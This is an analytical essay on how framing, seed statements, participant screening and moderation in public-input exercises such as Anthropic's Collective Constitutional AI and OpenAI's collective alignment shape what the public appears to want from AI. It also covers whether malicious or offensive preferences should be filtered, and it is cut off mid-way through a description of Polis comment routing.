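# How framing, seed statements and moderation shape what the public appears to want from AI

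## Why it matters whether the public wants malicious preferences excluded

In a public-input process, members of the public propose, vote on or rate principles or responses for an AI system. The AI developer Anthropic co-organised one in 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran another in 2025. These processes are appealing because somebody's values end up in a chatbot whatever its developer does, and the people who build chatbots are few and not typical of the public. Participants mostly agree that an AI should not be hateful, cruel or harmful. Their agreement looks as though it might settle an old question in moral philosophy about what to do with preferences that are themselves hateful or cruel.

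An AI meant to serve people's actual preferences will soon encounter malicious and offensive ones. Suppose one user wants a message that will make a former partner feel worthless, and wants it for no further reason. That is a malicious preference, a wish for another person's harm, humiliation or deprivation, held for its own sake. Suppose another user wants a racist joke to enjoy alone, and a novelist wants slurs for a villain's dialogue. Those are offensive preferences, wishes to say, hear or obtain content that others find degrading or hateful, whether or not anyone intends harm. A developer could adopt a preference filter, a rule that gives some preferences no weight when preferences are combined into a decision. The developer would then have to explain why these preferences don't count if the aim was to give people what they want.

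### Harsanyi's exclusion and its missing standard

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism, the view that morality should maximise social utility and that each person's own preferences determine what counts as utility for that person, rather than pleasure or some philosopher's list of worthwhile experiences. He based this on a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the final criterion for what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants.

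He did allow a correction, because people act on false beliefs, careless reasoning and strong emotion. He separated a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Only true preferences enter social utility. This correction still relies only on the person's own preferences, suitably informed.

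Harsanyi held that some preferences must be excluded even if they are a person's true preferences, and he named sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Correcting for error is not enough to exclude them, because a sadist who has all the facts and thinks clearly may still be a sadist. Harsanyi reasoned that utilitarian obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", because his hostile preferences are excluded.

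*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, by the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), works through cases that push utilitarians to exclude malicious preferences entirely rather than give them less weight. Bernard Williams imagined a large majority so prejudiced that it finds the presence of a small minority disagreeable. Adding up everyone's utility could then favour removing the minority. Amartya Sen imagined two ways for a poorer person to gain at a richer person's expense. In one, the government redistributes wealth from the richer person to the poorer. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer and enjoy it. If each person ends up with the same utility either way, a theory that counts only amounts of utility provides no way to distinguish redistribution from torture.

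R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought examples in which persecutors' desires outweigh their victims' suffering were too fantastic to test a moral theory, because no actual Nazi wanted Jews gone intensely enough. Chang replies that the desires need not be intense if enough people hold them. If $n$ persecutors each gain $g$ and $m$ victims each lose $l$, the total gain from persecution exceeds the total loss whenever $n/m > l/g$. Discounting the persecutors' gains by some factor $d$ changes the condition to $n/m > l/(dg)$, which a large enough majority still meets. Only $d = 0$ prevents this for a majority of any size, so malicious preferences must be filtered out entirely rather than discounted.

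The filter is hard to justify. Harsanyi's argument assumes goodwill, which does not come from the preferences being summed, since the sadist may have none to contribute. Ronald Dworkin tried to do better by distinguishing personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, for how goods and opportunities go to others. He argued that counting external preferences amounts to double counting, because a person's prospects would then depend on how much other people respect or like him as well as on what those people want for themselves. H. L. A. Hart's work suggests the opposite complaint, that leaving external preferences out is undercounting and denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Dworkin about what to exclude, but concedes that the charge of double counting only persuades someone who has already decided, on other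 grounds, that these preferences should not count.

Defenders of filters also disagree about where to draw the line. Dworkin's version excludes affection as well as hatred, so a special wish for one's own family or group to succeed doesn't count. Harsanyi included such attachments in 1977 but, as Chang notes, excluded them by 1988. Robert Goodin, who called these devices "input filters", hoped to justify them from the logic of collective decision itself, by arguing that a community that decides by adding up preferences has thereby accepted some limits on which ones it can add. That may be the most promising approach, but it requires a view about why the community adds up preferences in the first place, and people disagree about that too. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without a clear formal test. Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory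 of the distinction would be a major advance, but he left it for another occasion.

A moral philosopher can accept a standard that doesn't come from people's preferences. Such a standard is more awkward for a company that says it is only serving the public, because the company then has to choose it.

### Letting citizens choose the filter

There is an apparent way round this, which is to ask people whether they want the filter. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

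1. A filter that citizens themselves want needs no moral standard from outside their preferences.
2. Public-input processes show that citizens want malicious and offensive preferences excluded.
3. So the filter rests on citizens' own preferences.

Premise 1 is open to challenge. If nine people in ten want the filter and the tenth is the one whose wishes it excludes, the filter rests on the preferences of the nine, and we still need a reason why theirs should prevail. The premise is also circular for anyone who follows Dworkin. A wish that other people's cruel wishes should carry no weight is arguably an external preference itself, so his filter would discard the preferences that were supposed to justify it. Chang observes that a utilitarian who counts people's political convictions becomes, in part, a political pollster. Under the argument above, that role is acceptable.

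But a pollster's conclusion is only as reliable as the poll, which is why premise 2 matters. The following sections test premise 2, taking premise 1 as given for the sake of argument.

Premise 2 is broader than Harsanyi's argument, which covers the user who wants to crush a former partner but does not obviously cover the novelist, who wants nobody hurt, or even the man with his private joke. Harsanyi's reasoning from goodwill gives little support for excluding offensive preferences like theirs, so the case for excluding them would have to rest on the public's votes alone.

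The votes in question are endorsements of exclusion, in which a participant agrees with a statement that an AI should refuse, avoid or disregard malicious or offensive content or wishes. Clicking "Agree" beneath "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" is an example. On its face, that vote expresses a view about what a chatbot should say. Premise 2 treats it as a view about whose wishes should have weight, perhaps even as a second-order preference, which is a preference about which of one's own preferences should count. Both interpretations have to be inferred from the vote, and the design of the exercise can make the inference better or worse.

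### The two main exercises

Both exercises concern a document that a developer uses to steer a model. Anthropic's is a constitution, a list of principles written in ordinary language. A typical principle is "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". In Constitutional AI, the training method built around such lists, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and training moves the chatbot towards the kind of response that wins. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's employees put together the constitution then in use, taking inspiration from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other sources. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave by default and how far users and businesses may change that behaviour.

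Collective Constitutional AI set out to replace the employees' list with one from the public. Anthropic ran the project in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the aim as a constitution that "better reflects the public's values". Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and geography, but who all had to have some prior familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements one at a time and lets them answer "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, which are statements an organiser enters before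 anyone takes part. After casting at least 30 votes, participants could add their own statements for others to vote on. Participants cast 38,252 votes in total. The researchers selected the statements with the broadest support, reworded them as instructions to a model, and trained a chatbot on the resulting constitution.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged examples of a chatbot's behaviour rather than voting on rules. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts that the researchers had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with one response from GPT-4o and three that the researchers generated to cover different realistic opinions. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their ranking, scored a set of ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of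 their own. OpenAI then had a separate model rank the same responses by the Model Spec, compared the two sets of rankings, and used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. Participants could therefore come closest to endorsing a rule that excludes malicious preferences by ranking a refusal first or giving a high score to a criterion that calls for one, and someone would still have to infer the general rule from those particular cases.

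### Changing the principles and changing the evidence

In each exercise, an organizer wrote the instructions, chose the material and moderated any statements that participants submitted. One can ask whether those choices changed the final principles, and whether they changed what the votes show about the people who cast them. It is easy to mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to both.

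Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their seed statements "made a material difference in the final output", because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them (275 statements were in play after moderation) and only the earliest voters would have been more likely to see the seeds. Anthropic gives the same reason, and adds that the team could have selected different examples. If they are right, and participants would have proposed a rule against cruelty even without the seed saying that an AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty, the constitution would have come out much the same. But a vote for the organizers' sentence still cannot show whether the voter was already thinking about cruelty, or would have drawn the line in the same place.

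Suppose 1,000 people vote on "The AI should not insult people", and 900 agree. A participant submits "The AI should write an insult when a user asks for one", and the organizer rejects it as offensive. If it had gone to a vote, 300 of the same 1,000 people would have agreed. No plausible threshold would have admitted a statement with 30% support to the constitution, so the rejection does not change the final principles.

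Removing the other statement would, however, hide evidence of what some people meant by their first vote. If 900 of 1,000 people agreed with the first statement and 300 would have agreed with the other, at least 200 would have agreed with both. Those 200 did not mean that an AI should refuse every request for an insult. Perhaps they meant that the chatbot should not insult *them*. Without the other statement, an analyst cannot identify them and will probably count all 900 as wanting such requests refused.

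Huang and colleagues kept adding the best-supported statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. A cut-off at 60 would have produced a different constitution from the same votes, without requiring anyone to reinterpret what any participant wanted.

A developer who needs a workable list of principles can reasonably stop once the list looks stable. That is not enough to support Premise 2, which treats the votes as evidence of what people want. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation, saying that the prompts it pre-selected "shaped the feedback". OpenAI also reviewed its proposals internally, weighing safety policy, deployment constraints and risks the data could not show. Different prompts might therefore have led to the same Model Spec, even though participants would have been giving feedback about something else.

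## The instructions and the role they give participants

Before voting, participants in Collective Constitutional AI read a short page of instructions headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", which Huang and colleagues reprint in an appendix. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, regards such a page as part of an exercise's design. Its guide for organizers, *Prompt*, describes the opening text as setting "the frame, scope, and tone" of the comments participants submit.

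### What participants read

The word "rules" appears in the heading, throughout the text, and in the question above the voting buttons, "What rules should our AI follow?" A rule covers everyone who uses the chatbot, so anyone choosing one is deciding for strangers as well as for themselves. Most rules people meet in daily life, such as those at a school or swimming pool, are about what they mustn't do, so someone asked for chatbot rules might well start with prohibitions.

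The results count somewhat against that last guess. Over half of the principles in the public's constitution encourage good qualities, such as friendliness, whereas Anthropic's own constitution concentrated more on discouraging bad ones. So the word "rules" did not stop people from asking for positive things. It may still have led to more prohibitions than another word would have, but all the participants saw "rules", so we can't tell from their votes.

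The Polis guide suggests other opening questions, such as "What's your experience and how can we make things better?" If asked this about chatbots, someone might recall a chatbot refusing to help with a murder scene in her short story. To answer "What rules should our AI follow?", she has to turn that memory into a general rule, perhaps "The AI should help with violent fiction", and decide whether she wants it to apply to everyone. Some people will do that, but others will just vote on the existing rules, which was the main task. Participants could finish after voting on 40 rules, and adding one was optional.

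The researchers also told participants that they wanted the chatbot to fit the public's values "because it will be widely used and might have a significant effect". Wide use brings other people to mind, including children and people in distress. A "significant effect" could be good or bad, but a few lines later participants learned that their input would help organizations develop AI "responsibly", which makes the effect sound more like a danger. A participant who wants to be responsible has a reason to lean towards caution, because somebody might get hurt if she rejects a prohibition that was needed, while she will probably never notice the downside of agreeing to one that wasn't.

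The instructions also described the chatbot's uses, all of them respectable: giving people information, writing computer code and essays, and even helping with scientific research. They did not include telling jokes, writing a villain's dialogue or venting about a former partner, so participants had to think of these themselves before they could weigh how a rule would affect those uses.

The researchers also called the chatbot "our AI" and promised participants a part in decisions at "a leading AI lab". That role is a bit like a seat on a company's advisory panel, where people consider what the company should put its name to. Someone could think that no reputable firm should release a chatbot that insults people and still want a less reputable firm to release one.

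Participants read twice that the rules were "contributed by people like you". This was untrue for the first people to arrive, who voted on the researchers' seed statements, but became mostly true later. The phrase makes each statement look like a fellow citizen's view, which may make "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" harder to reject than if it seemed to come from an AI company's staff. I would not put much weight on this, because Huang and colleagues did not test the phrase and it may have had no effect.

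Some participants may not have read any of this. The Polis guide warns organizers that people probably won't read a long description. But the question about rules was directly above the voting buttons, so nobody could vote without seeing it.

### Choosing for everyone and choosing for oneself

Huang and colleagues define their goal as a model whose behaviour is "consistent with a public's preferences", and they acknowledge that people may dispute what those preferences are. In the instructions, they asked more narrowly for rules that fit the public's values. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, writing about environmental policy, distinguished what people judge right for the community as citizens from what they want for themselves as consumers, and argued that one can't substitute for the other.

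The novelist from the previous section wants slurs for a villain's dialogue. When organizers ask her to pick rules for a widely used chatbot, she thinks of teenagers and strangers using it and agrees that it should not say racist things. That evening she asks a chatbot for the dialogue and is annoyed when it refuses. She answered the organizers as a citizen and asked for the dialogue as a user, so she hasn't contradicted herself or lied. The organizers recorded only her view as a citizen.

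*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) measured a gap of this kind in six online surveys of US residents about a self-driving car that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The median answer about the most moral way to program the car was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties).

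The third survey (259 people) asked respondents to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, in particular a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66 on the scale. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 50 for one that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

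In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, once for how moral each one was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and once for how likely they were to buy a car that did. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for the respondents' own purchases.

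Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, since each person gains when others accept the rule and loses by accepting it personally. A rule against cruel messages can have the same structure. The man who wants to make his former partner feel worthless would rather she couldn't use a chatbot to do the same to him. He could sincerely vote for the rule as protection against everybody else while still wanting an exception for himself. His vote would then count as an endorsement of exclusion, even though his malicious preference hasn't changed.

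Survey respondents were also reluctant to make the sacrifice compulsory, which complicates any simple split between citizen and consumer. People can approve of a kind of conduct and welcome it in others but still oppose a law that requires it. Among the 376 people in the fifth survey, average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint in every scenario. It was highest for an algorithm that saved ten lives, where the confidence interval was 33 to 46 out of 100. In the sixth survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

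Participants in Collective Constitutional AI knew that the researchers would use the rules to "directly instruct" the chatbot, so they were answering a question closer to one about enforcement than one about morality. Their agreement may therefore have been firmer than the car respondents' moral approval. On the other hand, the rules would bind only one company's chatbot, and the instructions named ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. A participant who later disliked them could switch to another chatbot, so the rules would restrict her much less than a law on all cars would restrict a driver.

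The car surveys also have limits. Bonnefon and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers don't necessarily represent the US population. Participants weren't making real purchases, and the researchers caution that they measured opinion at the very start of a new public issue. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), which compares first-person with third-person scenarios, urges care in drawing early conclusions from such surveys.

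A larger difference is what people stand to lose. The car respondents had to imagine their own deaths, and sometimes their families'. Most people give up little or nothing when a chatbot refuses to write racist jokes, so their answers as citizens and as users may well agree. The gap matters for the minority who do want such content, whose preferences the filter would remove.

### How a frame changes the weight of a consideration

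Besides giving participants a role, instructions can make one consideration seem more important than another, even when the role stays the same. Political scientists have studied this effect on tolerance of hateful speech, a case close to the present one.

Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service instead of television, gave the same result.

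The researchers also looked into why, and found that the public order story changed how important people thought public order was. The stories made no difference to how readily free speech or public order came to mind, so the effect did not come from reminding people of public order.

If the same thing happens with chatbots, a participant who reads about significant effects and responsible development may still have free expression clearly in mind when she votes for a restriction, but give it less weight than she otherwise would. Asking her afterwards whether she had considered free expression would not reveal the effect, because she would truthfully say yes.

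A later experiment suggests that how a speech is described can matter about as much as its content. In *Interpreting and Tolerating Speech*, participants read a story about a speech that sharply criticised US foreign policy. The researchers varied the speech's content, the speaker's apparent ethnicity and how elites characterised the speech. According to LSE's *Americans' support for freedom of speech depends on who's doing the speaking*, describing the speech as advocating violence lowered tolerance about as much as a speech that explicitly did so. The researchers also examined what people inferred about the speaker's motives and the speech's likely consequences. This suggests that a frame can also change what people think is going on, as well as how much they care about it.

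Neither experiment was about chatbots, and both used much stronger frames than a remark about developing AI responsibly. A news story that presents a Klan rally as a threat to order gives readers a whole account of the event. The instructions in Collective Constitutional AI supplied a few phrases, and participants then read dozens of statements that raised other considerations. One of the seed statements defended free speech even for offensive content. The size of the effects in the two experiments is therefore not a reliable guide to how much the instructions influenced participants.

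Competing considerations can undo a frame. The Journalist's Resource reports that, in earlier experiments, two opposing messages received at the same time could cancel each other out. In two experiments published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when the messages arrive at different times. One tracked 1,302 people's views on the Patriot Act, a US anti-terrorism law, over 10 days, and the other tracked 749 people's views on an urban growth policy over 21 days. When days or weeks separated the opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the messages held more stable opinions.

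The fading suggests that instructions don't permanently change people's values. However, participants voted minutes after reading the instructions. Even if the influence of those phrases had gone a fortnight later, it would remain in the recorded votes, and the developer would train a model on those votes.

An organizer could include both considerations in the instructions, saying that some people worry about chatbots writing hurtful things and others worry about chatbots refusing reasonable requests. The evidence about simultaneous messages suggests that this would weaken the framing's influence in either direction. The instructions still wouldn't be neutral, because the organizer chose which two worries to mention, but a majority for a restriction would be harder to attribute to the framing.

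### Who got past the screening questions

Some participants had already discussed and read about AI before they saw the instructions. Huang and colleagues asked people which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, from a list that included generative AI, the economy, TikTok and the 2024 elections. They also asked what people had read news articles about in the last four months. They invited only those who chose generative AI both times.

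The researchers used the filter because pilots without it had produced more spam and other data problems, which their attempts to educate participants about the topic had not solved. The filter is hard to object to in principle, since a person with no idea what a chatbot is can't say much about how one should behave. The researchers assumed it would not bias the sample too much, citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023.

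But the filter was much stricter than that figure suggests, because many people had heard of ChatGPT without having both read an article about it and recently discussed it with somebody. However well the sample matched the population on demographics, it consisted of people who followed AI news and talked about it. They may have been more worried than average because they had read about the dangers, or more enthusiastic, which might be why they were reading. Either way, they had already met other people's framings of AI, so a few more phrases in the instructions may have influenced them less than they would have influenced a newcomer.

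Neither question asked whether people used a chatbot. Someone who used one every night for private purposes could fail the screen because he had never discussed the subject with anyone, while someone who had never used one could pass. It is impossible to tell how many private users the screen excluded, but they are the people most likely to know from experience what they would lose under a rule against offensive content.

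Huang and colleagues recommend more extensive education and more time for deliberation in communities with little exposure to AI. That would let people the screen excluded take part. But the organizer would have to decide what to include in the educational material, which raises the same difficulty as the instructions, in a longer text.

### The case for asking people as citizens

A defender of the exercise can reply that this is a strength. Rules for a widely used chatbot affect people who never voted on them, so participants ought to think about others. Similarly, a town setting the speed limit outside a school should ask residents what the limit should be rather than how fast they enjoy driving. Telling participants that their votes have consequences is also honest, and probably gets more careful answers than presenting the exercise as a game. There is also no neutral alternative, since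 asking people what they want from their own private chatbot gives them a role too, and one less suited to making public rules.

This seems right as a defence of the procedure. Huang and colleagues were looking for principles to govern a shared system, and a civic question suits that purpose. The votes are evidence of what participants, thinking as members of the public, were willing to have the chatbot do.

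But this defence weakens the argument that citizens themselves want malicious and offensive preferences excluded. If the civic frame is right because it leads people to set aside their private wishes, the votes can't also be a record of those wishes. In Dworkin's terms, the instructions collected external preferences, about how a chatbot should treat people in general, and few personal ones. Treating the civic answer as the truer preference requires a further argument, beyond the votes themselves.

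A town that votes for 20 miles an hour outside the school has a good speed limit, but the vote doesn't show how fast residents want to drive, or how many of them voted for the limit with other drivers in mind.

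## Seed statements and the order in which statements are shown

The first participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted only on the researchers' seed statements. Later participants saw a mix of seed statements and statements written by other participants, and the software chose which one each person saw next.

### Why organizers write seeds

Seed statements give the first visitors to a Polis conversation something to do. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) gives this as the practical reason for using them, and adds that they help establish the conversation's tone. The platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, had similarly written in *Polis* (2021) that they expected seeds to "help set the tenor".

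Huang and colleagues had another reason for using seeds. In pilots without them, participants were often confused and proposed statements that were out of scope. The seeds gave people examples of suitable statements. That is a good reason to use them, but it also means that seeds affect what people write. At the very least, they changed what participants thought a rule for a chatbot could be about.

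The 21 seeds in Collective Constitutional AI were a typical number for a Polis conversation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organizers prepared a median of 23 seeds, with the middle half of conversations having between 16 and 32. By the end, seeds made up 17.6% of the statements in the median conversation. The share in Collective Constitutional AI was lower, at about 8%, if the 275 statements left after moderation include the seeds.

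### From the seeds to the public's constitution

Huang and colleagues wanted a diverse set of seeds, so they labelled candidates by whether each one promoted a behaviour, discouraged one, concerned rights, was potentially controversial and so on, and tried to spread the labels fairly evenly. Anthropic's own constitution inspired seven of the seeds.

The table compares the seeds, in shortened form, with the 75 principles in the public's constitution. Some matches are a matter of judgement.

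| Seed statement | Inspired by Anthropic's constitution | Labelled potentially controversial | Counterpart in the public's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | | | Yes |
| Balance both sides on political controversies | | | Similar idea, from participants' own statements |
| Don't say racist or sexist things | | | Yes |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | Yes | | Yes |
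| Don't harm the user or anyone else | | | Yes |
| Act on values of universal human equality | Yes | | Yes |
| Respect rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Yes | | Yes |
| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes | | Yes |
| Don't appear to give official professional advice | | | None |
| Don't act as if it has a human identity | | | Loose: identify itself as an AI |
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | Yes | Yes | Loose: part of a rule on misinformation |
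| Be obedient to the user | | | None |
| Don't threaten humanity | Yes | | Yes |
| Give information only when very confident of it | | | Yes |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prioritise marginalised communities | | Yes | None |
| Address historical injustices and systemic bias | | Yes | None |
| Protect free speech, even for offensive content | | Yes | None |
| Put the common good before individual rights | | Yes | None |
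| Put individual liberty before collective welfare | | Yes | None |
| Support democracy | | Yes | None |

Nine of the 21 seeds have a clear counterpart. These include the four seeds against racist or sexist remarks, threats, harm and cruelty, which bear most directly on malicious and offensive preferences. The researchers had labelled eight seeds potentially controversial, including the one on free speech, and none of these has a direct counterpart.

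Comparing two published lists can't show that a seed caused the principle it resembles. Participants might well have written a rule against racist remarks anyway. They submitted "AI should not encourage racism" and "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference", which the researchers merged with the seed into a single principle. The seeds don't seem to have had an advantage in the selection. The cut-off for the constitution was slightly above the median score for agreement across opinion groups, so a little under half of all statements passed it. The seeds' rate, nine out of 21 or 43%, is about what one would expect from any 21 statements in the pool.

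Still, some of the principles in the public constitution came from Anthropic. "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in both constitutions. Anthropic's employees had it in their list, the researchers turned it into a seed statement, participants agreed with it, and the researchers turned it back into an instruction. Five of the seven seeds inspired by Anthropic's constitution became public principles in this way, most of them in slightly different words. Participants could have voted these seeds down, so their agreement is meaningful, but only as approval of ideas that someone else had drafted.

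A statement needed strong agreement in every opinion group to get into the constitution, so the free speech seed could have missed the cut-off even if a clear majority agreed with it. The researchers had labelled that seed potentially controversial, but not the seeds against cruelty and racism. In effect, they predicted which seeds would divide people, and the result is consistent with their prediction.

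Spreading the labels evenly also didn't balance the seeds on any particular subject. On malicious and offensive wishes, four seeds supported restriction and one supported permission. The seeds about being helpful and obedient would implicitly favour a user who wanted a cruel message, but a participant could easily agree with both without thinking of that user.

Polis' *Seed Comments*, a page of the platform's documentation, recommends including comments on both sides of an issue. Huang and colleagues included one seed for individual liberty and one for the common good. They had no such pair for insults or cruelty, understandably, since a seed in favour of cruelty would look like trolling. But a decent person could agree with a milder seed, such as "The AI should write a mean joke about a friend if the user asks for one", and it would have given people who want some offensive content a statement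 to vote for.

### Did 275 statements dilute the seeds?

Huang and colleagues defend their use of seed statements on the grounds that participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. This defence is partly right, but it is weakest for the people who wrote the first new statements, when seeds were still the majority.

Early on, participants didn't need the full 30 votes to add a statement, because voting on everything available was enough. At the start the pool held 21 seeds and nothing else, so the first person to write had already voted on all of them. So had everyone who wrote before the pool grew beyond 30 statements. It follows that at least the first ten statements to join the pool came from people who had voted on every seed. (The 40 votes mentioned in the instructions can't have been a strict minimum for everyone, because the researchers report an average of 34. If that number had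 applied to writing, the first 20 statements would have come from people who had seen every seed.)

Later participants did see fewer seeds. If the software had chosen statements purely at random, someone who voted on 30 out of 100 statements would have seen about six seeds on average, and someone who voted on 30 out of 275 would have seen about two. Only around 8% of people in the second situation would have seen no seeds at all. Each would have had a 37% chance of seeing at least one of the four prohibitions, but an 11% chance of seeing the free speech seed.

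Those figures cover only direct exposure. Seeds can also influence later participants indirectly, through the statements that early participants write. Suppose an early participant reads the seed about racist remarks and adds a rule against bullying, and the next participant reads both and adds a rule against hate speech. The seeds are now a smaller share of the pool, but a newcomer is more likely than before to see a prohibition. Both people might have written the same rules without any seeds, though, and we can't determine which happened from the number of statements in the pool, because it would be the same either way.

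The public's constitution contains principles against bullying, sexual harassment, hatred, bigotry and hate speech, although the researchers had not seeded any of these specifically. Participants may have cared about malice without prompting, or they may have been extending themes they had picked up from the statements already on the list.

There is some evidence that participants thought for themselves. They proposed principles about access for people with disabilities, creativity, and an AI not being jealous of humans. One participant suggested that AI should be an ordained minister, but the idea did not win broad support. Another statement became a principle that the chatbot should go along with the flow of conversation "without filter". The participant who wrote it may not have had offensive content in mind, but the principle is more permissive than any surviving seed statement. Evidently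 a permissive statement could win broad support once someone had written it.

Another way to test the defence is to remove the seeds from the analysis. *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys* (2019) describes a survey method in which respondents also react to earlier responses. For a poll on the US presidential election, the researchers wrote six seed responses typical of Clinton supporters and six typical of Trump supporters. They thought seeds could widen a respondent's frame of reference but could also bias the result, so they excluded them from the analysis after identifying the opinion groups.

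If Huang and colleagues had done the same, the public's constitution would have lost its principles about threats and about torture, slavery and cruelty, which came only from seeds. It would have kept its principles about racism and harm, because similar statements from participants were also included, and those about hatred, bullying and hate speech. A chatbot trained on the shorter list would probably still have learned to avoid malicious content, so the researchers' defence holds up fairly well for the final output. But removing the seeds afterwards can't undo any influence they had on participants who read them before writing the other principles.

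### What happens when participants can add to the list

Polis is a type of wiki survey, a survey that respondents help to write. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, introduced the method and tested it on their website All Our Ideas, where people choose between two ideas at a time and can add their own. The New York City Mayor's Office used the site to ask how to make the city greener. It supplied 25 seeds and admitted 244 of the 464 ideas that the 1,436 respondents contributed. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, used the site to ask about priorities in education. It supplied 60 seeds and admitted 231 of the 534 ideas that respondents contributed.

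Salganik and Levy scored each idea by its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen rival for a randomly chosen respondent. Respondents had written eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas in New York and seven of the ten in the OECD's survey. An organizer's starting list therefore doesn't have to dominate the results.

On average, though, the respondents' ideas scored lower than the seeds. They took most of the top places because there were many more of them and their scores varied more, which also put more of them at the bottom. This is encouraging for an organizer who wants to find the best ideas. It is weaker evidence on whether the seeds shaped what people thought of, because everyone in each survey started from the same list. New York's winning idea, for instance, was to keep the drinking water clean by banning fracking in the city's watershed. Staff at the Mayor's Office said they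 would have talked more generally about protecting the watershed, so the respondent's idea was a more specific version of a goal the office already had.

In Polis, by contrast, seeds get less agreement on average than participants' statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than their authors, Gelauff found that 70.1% of opening seeds won majority agreement, compared with 84.2% of participants' statements. Disagreement made up 29.4% of the votes on seeds and 17.0% of those on participants' statements. This may be because organizers deliberately include contentious seeds, as Huang and colleagues did, or because participants learn from the statements they see what other people tend to accept, and write accordingly. Gelauff can't separate these explanations, and thinks the order of display may also play a part. Agreement is common in Polis whatever the topic. Of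 the statements with at least ten votes from others, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement, so agreement with a rule against cruelty has to exceed disagreement by quite a bit before its support looks unusual.

An older split-ballot experiment that Salganik and Levy recount gives a stronger reason to worry about starting lists. Researchers randomly split a sample and asked both groups what they valued in a job, one with an open question and the other with a list of five answers. Virtually everyone who got the list chose from it, but nearly 60% of those who got the open question gave an answer that wasn't on the list.

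A Polis participant is somewhere between the two. She can add a statement of her own, but few participants do. In the conversations Gelauff analysed, only 15.8% wrote anything. The rest respond only to statements already on the list. If nobody has written "The AI may use slurs in a villain's dialogue", a participant who would have agreed with it votes on other statements instead.

*Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, written by someone who has helped people run these conversations for years, compares seeds to the chalk lines on a playing field. An organizer who wants people to feel allowed to be informal, or silly, or even to troll a little has to seed "those corners of the field too". It also suggests leaving gaps for participants to fill, and starting seeds with "I feel" or "I believe" so that participants realise their emotions are acceptable input.

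All 21 seeds in Collective Constitutional AI began with "The AI should" or its negative. They showed participants how to write rules, which is what the researchers needed, but none suggested that participants could write about themselves. The man with the private racist joke would have had to be the first to write something like "I sometimes want jokes that I wouldn't repeat in public". The advice about chalk lines comes from experience rather than an experiment, but it fits the unseeded pilots, where people didn't know what they were supposed to write.

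### How Polis chooses the next statement

Once the pool is larger than most people have patience for, it matters which statements they see. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on about an eighth of the final pool on average. Polis makes the choice by comment routing, a weighted lottery. Small and colleagues give the weight of a statement $c$ as

$$\text{Priority}(c) = \left[P_{\text{agree}}(c)\,\bigl(1-P_{\text{pass}}(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+E(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+2^{\,3-N(c)/5}\bigr)\right]^2$$

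$N$ is the number of votes on the statement so far. $P_{\text{agree}}$ is the estimated probability that a participant will agree with the statement. It equals the number of agreeing votes plus one, divided by $N+2$. $P_{\text{pass}}$ is the same estimate for passes. Both equal one half before anyone has voted.

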